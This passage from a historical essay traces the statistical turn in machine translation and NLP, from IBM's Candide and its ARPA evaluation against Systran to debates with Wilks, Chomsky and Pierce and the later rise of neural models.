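In its first test, in 1990, the program translated 73 Hansard sentences using an English vocabulary of 1,000 words. It translated 35 of them (48 per cent) reasonably, including four that matched the official translation exactly. Another 27 translations were ungrammatical.

The full system was called Candide. Berger, Brown and colleagues describe the 1994 version in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*. They trained it on 2,205,733 sentence pairs, which took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations, or ten days if all of them ran without a break. In their own test, they marked translations of 100 Hansard sentences as correct or incorrect. The sentences had at most 15 words, and none came from the training text. The 1992 system translated 45 correctly and the 1993 system 62. This was clear progress, but the test was easy because the sentences were short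 and came from the kind of text Candide was trained on.

ARPA, which was funding the work, set a harder test. White and O'Connell's *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* describes the 1993 round, in which the French texts were 22 news stories and articles about company mergers. The competing system was Systran, a commercial rule-based system that some considered the best in the world.

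Eleven native speakers of English judged the output in three ways. For fluency, they rated from 1 to 5 how well formed each sentence was, without reference to the French. For adequacy, they read an expert's translation divided into fragments of about 11 words, and rated on the same scale how much of each fragment's meaning the machine translation contained. For comprehension, they answered questions using only the machine translation. The organisers divided the average ratings by 5, so a fluency of 0.580 means an average of 2.9 out of 5, and the lowest possible score is 0.2.

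| | Candide 1992 | Candide 1993 | Systran 1992 | Systran 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.466 | 0.540 |
| Adequacy | 0.575 | 0.670 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Comprehension | – | 0.729 | – | 0.813 |

Candide wrote more fluent English, but Systran conveyed more of the French text's meaning. Adequacy and comprehension should matter more to someone who needs a document's content, so on the face of it Candide lost. Its lead in fluency was also small, and White, O'Connell and Carlson, in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found large variation within each system's scores when they first tried the method on the 1992 output.

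The result could be considered a win for Candide, given where it started. The project was about six years old and had trained its system on parliamentary debate rather than business news, while Systran was already a commercial product. Candide had also cut Systran's lead in adequacy from 0.111 to 0.073 in a year, although Systran was improving too. People using a tool that showed them Candide's draft translated in 62.5 per cent of the time they took by hand, though the tool's built-in dictionary may account for some of the time saved.

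Mitchell, in *Whether Something Works*, a history of the dispute, argues that evaluations like this one helped statistical systems succeed by comparing machines with each other instead of with human translators. The 1993 results don't fit this argument very well. The judges also scored translations that novices had made by hand, which received 0.83 to 0.84, far above either machine. The rule-based system also beat Candide on two of three measures.

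### "The crude force of computers is not science"

The project had met with hostility from the start. In March 1988 an anonymous reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, wrote that researchers had "universally recognized" the statistical approach to translation as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was "simply beyond the scope" of the conference. Jelinek quotes this as a rejection, but *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) appears in the proceedings of that year's COLING in Budapest. The organisers may have overruled the reviewer, but Jelinek does not explain the discrepancy.

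The reviewer had little evidence to judge, since Brown and colleagues admitted in the paper that their project was less than a year old and that they had no translations to show. The reviewer was also right that the idea was old, since the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed it in 1949. In 1990 the IBM group said nobody had made it work because computers had been too weak and there had been too little machine-readable text.

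By June 1992 the dispute was the official theme of a machine translation conference in Montreal, "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods in MT". The empiricists learned from data, while the rationalists wrote rules based on linguistic theory. In a trade-press report, *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground*, Whitecomb (1992) took the theme as a sign of how far the field had already moved towards statistics. Another participant replied in Language Industry Monitor's *TMI ’92* (1992) that people at the meeting had acknowledged that the labels were misleading.

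Mercer called his keynote address "Rationalist MT: another cargo cult or just plain snake oil?" But when a rival asked how he would remove the remaining errors from his own system, he answered, according to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not."

The meeting closed with a mock "medieval disputation", in which the organisers asked speakers to defend the approach they did not practise. Church, whose tagger relied on counts, spoke for the rationalists. "With friends like statistics, who needs linguistics?" he asked, and he compared statistics to a free lunch that might not be any good. Geoffrey Sampson, also for the rationalists, said that people already knew a lot about how languages work and should tell the computer, instead of giving it Hansard and hoping for the best. Ronald Kaplan, for the empiricists, complained that rule-based programs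 were fragile and suffered "catastrophes" on real text.

These speeches show that each camp knew the other's best arguments, though they are poor evidence of what anyone believed. Summing up, the veteran researcher Martin Kay said the two positions were more alike than they seemed. He thought the empiricists also needed facts about how readers react to and interpret texts.

### Was it stone soup?

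Yorick Wilks, who worked on meaning-based methods, gave the rationalists' keynote, later printed as *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994). In the folk tale, a traveller offers to make soup from a stone, then asks for a few other ingredients to improve the taste. Wilks said that IBM's purely statistical system had stalled at translating about 40 per cent of sentences acceptably, and that "all flavor and progress" now came from the linguistics IBM had added.

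Candide used linguistic knowledge. Before translating, it replaced each French verb with its infinitive and a tense marker, and each noun with its singular and a number marker. It also turned "ne ... pas" into a single item and split "du" into "de le". On the English side, "my aunt's pen" became "dummy-article pen 's my aunt", which has the same order as "le stylo de ma tante". Candide translated names and numbers by rule, and a last step turned the rearranged English back into normal English.

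These steps addressed a weakness in the statistics. The French verb "manger" has 39 forms, but only 13 occur in the training text used in 1993. A program that treats each form as a separate word learns nothing about "parlent" from seeing "parle". Magerman's parser had the same problem with singulars and plurals.

They also seem to have helped a lot. *Analysis, Statistical Transfer, and Synthesis in Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992), a paper for the Montreal meeting, reports that a version with such transformations correctly translated 60 per cent of 100 short test sentences. If Wilks's 40 per cent comes from a comparable test, the added linguistics raised accuracy by around 20 points. The rise from 45 to 62 on IBM's later test is harder to interpret, because Berger and colleagues do not say how much each change contributed. Candide also had new statistical parts,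 including a model that used the surrounding words to choose translations for the 2,000 most common English words.

Wilks was therefore right that the system used hand-written steps, but he went too far in crediting them with all the progress. Those steps mostly made French and English look more alike, which gave the system more examples of each pattern to count. It still chose nearly all the words and their order using probabilities learned from Hansard.

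Wilks also accused the group of "bad faith" for attacking linguistics while borrowing from it. Mercer's snake-oil title invited that charge, but the group's papers mostly don't support it. The 1988 paper says its authors are "keeping an open mind" about grammar, the 1990 paper announces work on word forms, and the 1993 paper says "it is not our intention to ignore linguistics". Even Wilks thought IBM had done better than many sceptics expected, and that the useful question was now how to combine the two approaches.

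### From phrases to neural networks

Brown and Mercer left IBM in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Other researchers continued working on translation, and in the early 2000s they began translating short runs of words as units, which dealt with cases like "to go". They typically extracted these phrases from word alignments made with the IBM models.

In *20 Years of WMT*, a talk on the field's main series of open evaluations, Koehn (2025) describes the 2006 round as an "early battle of methods" between Systran and several kinds of statistical system. Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system in 2007, and by the end of the decade phrase-based statistical translation dominated research.

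Neural networks were first used in these systems as better language models, from about 2011. Within a few years, a single network could do the whole task, taking in the French and producing the English word by word. Such a network estimates P(E|F) directly. The IBM group had avoided this, but its reason no longer applied because the new networks could produce well-formed English without a separate language model. The Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, began as a translation model, and its inventors tested it on data from the 2014 evaluation.

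Large language models entered the evaluations in 2023, and by November 2025 they accounted for "essentially all submissions", according to Koehn. In 2026, people can get translations from general-purpose models. Koehn says that such models never learned to translate entirely without example translations, and certainly don't now. He also reports that human judges still struggle to agree on a translation's quality, and asks whether automatic scores still work as translations improve.

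## What each side predicted, and what happened

Now that large language models dominate translation, one can check what both sides expected. The oldest claim comes from Chomsky's 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*.

### Chomsky's arguments

Chomsky compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky assumed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule out both "on identical grounds as equally 'remote' from English". Yet English speakers can tell that the first is grammatical, though nonsensical, and that the second is ungrammatical.

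Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), pointed out a hidden assumption, that a model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. Smoothing removes the zeros, and one smoothing method was published in 1953. But smoothing alone doesn't distinguish the two strings. When IBM's weighted average has seen none of the word pairs, it falls back on the frequencies of single words, and both strings contain the same five words.

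Pereira therefore used a model that generalises from similar words. It has 16 hidden classes, and the next word y depends on the current word x only through the class c:

$$P(y|x) = \sum_c P(y|c)\,P(c|x)$$

Training finds the classes by repeated guessing and recounting, much as IBM found its alignments. Suppose that "green" never precedes "ideas" in the corpus but often precedes other nouns. To use invented numbers, training might put "green" with probability 0.9 in a class that nouns usually follow, and that class might produce "ideas" with probability 0.001. This class alone then gives "ideas" a probability of 0.0009 after "green". Training might also put "ideas" with probability 0.9 in a class that verbs usually follow, and that class might produce "green" with probability 0.00001. This class gives "green" a probability of only 0.000009 after "ideas", a hundred times less.

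Pereira trained the model on newspaper text and found the first string about 200,000 times as probable as the second. For a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the model needs about 160,000 probabilities, while a table of all word pairs needs 25 million.

Chomsky's claim was about "any statistical model", so one counterexample refutes it, even though it involves only one pair of strings. Probability still differs from grammaticality, since a common mistake can be more probable than a rare correct sentence. According to *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025), most language models rank the two strings the same way Pereira's does, and the apparent disagreement comes from Chomsky's imprecise use of "probability" and "statistical model".

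Chomsky's other argument is stronger. In "The man who said that the ships were leaving is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man". A trigram model predicts it from the two words before it, "were leaving", which give no information about the subject. A longer window doesn't solve the problem, because the clause in the middle can always be longer than the window. IBM's researchers agreed. Berger and colleagues wrote that even the smoothed trigram model "leaves much to be desired" because it misses connections between distant words.

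Chomsky extended this argument to every machine with a fixed number of internal states, including the hidden Markov models in IBM's recogniser. Such a machine can store the fact that a subject is singular over any distance. But clauses can nest, as when an "either ... or" sits inside an "if ... then", and a machine with ten states cannot distinguish eleven different numbers of unfinished clauses. The proof is correct, but its practical importance is doubtful because, as Church notes in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, nesting deeper than two or three levels is hard to find in a corpus.

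None of this rules out statistical models in general. Collins's parser of 1997 assigns probabilities to the steps that build a tree, so it combines grammatical structure with statistics. Chomsky was right about trigrams, and in principle about finite machines, but wrong about statistical models as a whole. His broad claim damaged the field by helping to turn it away from data. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, an essay on the field as of about 2001, also blames discouraging results in machine learning and a lack of computing power for that turn.

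Chomsky and others also argued that children hear too little language to learn a grammar unless they are born with a faculty specifically for language. Pereira accepted that any learner needs some constraints, but saw no reason they had to be specific to language. Large language models are evidence for Pereira's view, because they are general-purpose networks that learned to produce fluent, grammatical sentences from text. However, they needed far more language than any child hears, so their success doesn't settle how children learn grammar.

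### Pierce on speech recognition

In the abstract of his 1969 letter, which IEEE (2021) reprinted, Pierce wrote that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away". This was a good forecast, and much better than that of the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who according to Communications of the ACM estimated in 1960 that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965. IBM's Tangora still needed a pause after every word fifteen years after Pierce's letter, and Jelinek still called the problem unsolved after forty.

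Pierce also wrote that a machine that typed whatever people said was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. He quoted the psychologist William James, who had observed that memory supplies much of what listeners think they hear. This is a good reason to expect a recogniser based on sound alone to fail, and it is why IBM's recogniser also had a language model. But Pierce's condition was far too strong. Liberman judged recognition "quite workable in many applications" by 2010, when the language models were still mostly tables of short word sequences. OpenAI's Whisper, a 2022 recogniser, transcribes dozens of languages but cannot hold a conversation.

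Pierce's complaint that researchers learned nothing from their elaborate systems held up better than the claim of impossibility. Liberman credits Jelinek's group with solving this problem by comparing algorithms on fixed data, using a score chosen in advance. Pierce had wanted researchers to do the basic science first, but in Liberman's view the engineering came first, and over decades it produced tools that linguists could then use for science.

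### Wilks on the ceiling

Wilks, whose 1994 paper made the "stone soup" charge, also asked whether purely statistical translation had a natural ceiling, and gave several reasons to expect one. English is about 50 per cent redundant, so statistics might get only about half of the sentences right. Statistical document retrieval had stayed below 80 per cent after 35 years of work. IBM's program for matching sentences was, by Wilks's account, only 80 per cent accurate. A trigram model covered only three words at a time.

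The redundancy argument is weak. Redundancy measures how well one can guess part of a text from the rest of it, but a translator also has the French sentence, which supplies most of what the English leaves open. The argument about the three-word window was sound, but it applied only to trigrams. Today's language models translate without a hand-written grammar or dictionary. Their training goes beyond corpus statistics to include human ratings and other later steps, but these additions are not the symbolic structures that Wilks said researchers "will go on using" for translation.

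Wilks also doubted that anyone could imagine "doing summarization or question answering by purely statistical methods". There was little evidence either way at the time. In the same volume, Sparck Jones (1994) wrote in *Natural Language Processing*, a history of the field, that nobody had yet attempted summarising "in any truly flexible or powerful way". By 2025 people used language models for both tasks every day. The models still make mistakes, but Wilks had doubted that the approach was possible at all.

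Wilks made the most specific prediction, which was about how much context models could use. He wrote that generating whole novels would be trivial if models could predict each word from a chain of 75,000 words, but that going beyond three words was "just not practical". In 2025 several commercial models accepted a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which is roughly 750,000 English words, or ten times the length of Wilks's chain.

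Wilks was right, however, that tables of counts cannot handle long contexts. A 5,000-word vocabulary allows 625 trillion four-word sequences, and a particular sequence of 75,000 words will almost never occur twice, so counts cannot be used to predict what follows it. Neural networks do not need the bigger table that Wilks assumed a longer context required. They compute the next word's probability from all the preceding words, using a formula whose size does not grow with the length of the text.

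Another example was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". A Spanish translator has to decide whether "several" is masculine or feminine, which means working out who fell. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method getting this right. He conceded that statistics could cover any phenomenon, given a large enough corpus, but dismissed this as a truism that would not lead to practical methods. Larger corpora did lead to practical methods, and by about 2020 language models had largely solved the Winograd Schema Challenge, a standard test made up of similar puzzles.

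Wilks's predictions about economics and the near future were more accurate. He warned that few languages had anything like Hansard, and machine translation is still worse for languages with little text. He also expected hybrids of rules and statistics to do well, and they did for some years.

### What the advocates expected

The statisticians' record is mixed too. Jelinek's group was "sure" that a suitable grammar would beat trigrams. In 1994, Berger and colleagues listed a grammar-based language model first among the most promising directions for Candide. The model used a link grammar, which connects related words across a sentence, with probabilities learned from text. Candide used trigrams to pick its 140 best candidate translations, then tried small changes to them and used the link grammar to help rank the results.

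In the late 1990s Jelinek and Ciprian Chelba built a language model that parsed each sentence as it went along. It modestly outperformed a trigram model, but the approach never became standard. In 2009 Jelinek wrote that the improvement from another refinement, based on decision trees, did not justify the complication now that the internet supplied so much text. Trigram models eventually gave way to neural networks that had no built-in grammar. The IBM group and its critics had both seen that a good model needed long-range connections, but they wrongly thought that someone would have to build in grammatical structure to get them.

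The advocates also underestimated how completely they would win. Church recalls that "all we wanted was a seat at the table". Even Pereira recalls, in Google Research's collection of memories, being "not fully convinced" by Jelinek's programme at first. Jelinek underestimated the next change. In the 2009 lecture he joked that the problems were so far from solved that new students need not worry about having to change fields in mid-career. The field survived, but a student who began a doctorate on phrase-based translation that year saw neural networks replace that method within about seven years.

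Church's 2011 article made the boldest forecast. It described a swing between rationalism and empiricism every twenty years or so, and listed "2010s: A Return to Rationalism?" Church reasoned that researchers had already dealt with the easy facts, those that short word sequences can capture. He therefore expected translation research to make "more and more use of richer and richer linguistic representations", and syllable stress to matter soon in speech recognition.

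This prediction was reasonable in 2011, when translation researchers were already turning to syntax for language pairs such as English and Japanese, whose word orders differ greatly. Church was also right that progress would require capturing longer-range dependencies. But neural networks captured them with less explicit linguistics than before, so the field did not return to it. Church had also urged students to study the objections to neural networks by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who wrote in 1988 that little of significance had changed in that field since 1969.

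### How fast the field changed

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), measured the shift using about 12,500 papers from the field's main conferences and journal. They used a program that treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. They calculated each topic's share of each year's papers from 1978 to 2006.

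Probabilistic models began to rise as a topic around 1988. Statistical parsing and statistical translation followed, while the combined share of topics about meaning fell steeply until about 2001. The method tracks vocabulary, so it can't show whether a paper's approach worked. Church cites two independent surveys of the field's main annual meeting, by Bob Moore and by Jelinek, that show the same shift. He calls the shift "striking (and no longer controversial)".

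Hall and colleagues also looked at the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the new topics, including those by Church, DeRose and the IBM translation group. Six were about speech or by authors who had published on speech recognition. Only one appeared at the field's main annual meeting. The new methods thus came largely from speech research, a neighbouring field, and entered through other conferences. By 1994, about six years later, Sparck Jones, a senior observer, was already calling the period since the late 1980s one of "massive data-bashing". The whole change took perhaps fifteen years.

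### Why it happened then

One explanation is that much more text became available. Church and Mercer wrote in 1993 that the million-word Brown Corpus had seemed large ten years earlier, but that many sites now had hundreds of millions or even billions of words. Pereira calls faster computers with more storage the "proximate cause", but adds that they would have been useless without models that could generalise to new data. More text and faster machines must be a large part of the explanation, because every count in a trigram model depends on them, unlike a hand-written rule.

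Liberman credits shared tests for how quickly people changed their minds. In 1986 Charles Wayne began a speech programme at the US defence research agency in which every group used the same data and the same automatic score. Researchers complained that it was like being back in kindergarten, but newcomers could join easily, and steady gains gave the agency a reason to keep paying. The tests did not always favour statistics, and the rule-based Systran beat the statistical Candide on two of three measures. But researchers could use them to show that a method worked even if it had no theoretical prestige.

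Church also cites scarce funding as a cause. Artificial intelligence was in a slump from 1987 to 1993, which made researchers receptive to an approach that promised reliable results. Scarce funding can't be a sufficient explanation, because rules and logic remained dominant through a similar slump from 1974 to 1980. More likely, the available text and computers made the methods work, shared tests showed that they worked, and the shortage of money made researchers more willing to try them.

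### Could anyone have known in 1990?

People have since drawn general lessons from this history, and one way to test them is to ask what a forecaster applying them in 1990 would have predicted. By then IBM's speech recogniser worked, researchers reported accuracy of at least 95 per cent for statistical taggers, and IBM's translator could handle about half of a set of easy sentences.

The best-known lesson comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include speech recognition, chess, Go and computer vision.

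A forecaster who had believed Sutton's lesson in 1990 would have correctly predicted that corpora would beat grammars, but could not have said when. Hand-written rules still won the tagging comparison of 1997. The lesson also wouldn't have helped the forecaster choose between trigrams and neural networks, since both learn from data. Because Sutton partly derived the lesson from this episode, its agreement with what happened is weak evidence for it.

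The lesson is also hard to apply. Many people treat large language models as its best confirmation. Sutton doubted this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, because the models learn by imitating what people have written instead of from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Language models have kept improving since then, partly through reinforcement learning. A forecaster in 1990 would have had a similar difficulty with treebanks, because they are data to learn from but also contain a great deal of human knowledge. Someone who avoided them on principle would have missed the best parsers of the next decade.

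A forecaster using Church's pendulum in 1990 would have correctly predicted that decade's swing to empiricism. But the forecaster would have had only two earlier phases to go on, the 1950s and the 1970s, and the next prediction from the same pattern was wrong. Church concedes that the 1930s don't fit either, and that he drew the curve "to make a point".

According to a lecture course from the University of Edinburgh, linguistics will be essential once computers stop getting exponentially bigger. In 1990, this would have implied that statistics would keep winning as long as the hardware kept growing. That forecast would have been useful only to someone who also knew how long the growth would last.

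Linguists' recent answers are mostly about what linguistics is for. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models are relevant to linguistic theory but don't replace it. They think the models support theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and speakers learn it from use. A linguist who held that view in 1990 might have been slower to dismiss Jelinek, but the view offers no way to predict which program will translate better.

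In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2025), Opitz, Wein and Schneider list areas where the field still needs linguists, including building data sets, designing evaluations, handling languages with little text and interpreting what models do. The list would have been quite an accurate forecast in 1990 of where linguists would be useful. People trained in linguistics annotated the Penn Treebank, and a linguist organised the committee that produced the standard parsing score. But nobody could have learned from the list that the best translation programs would one day work without a parser.
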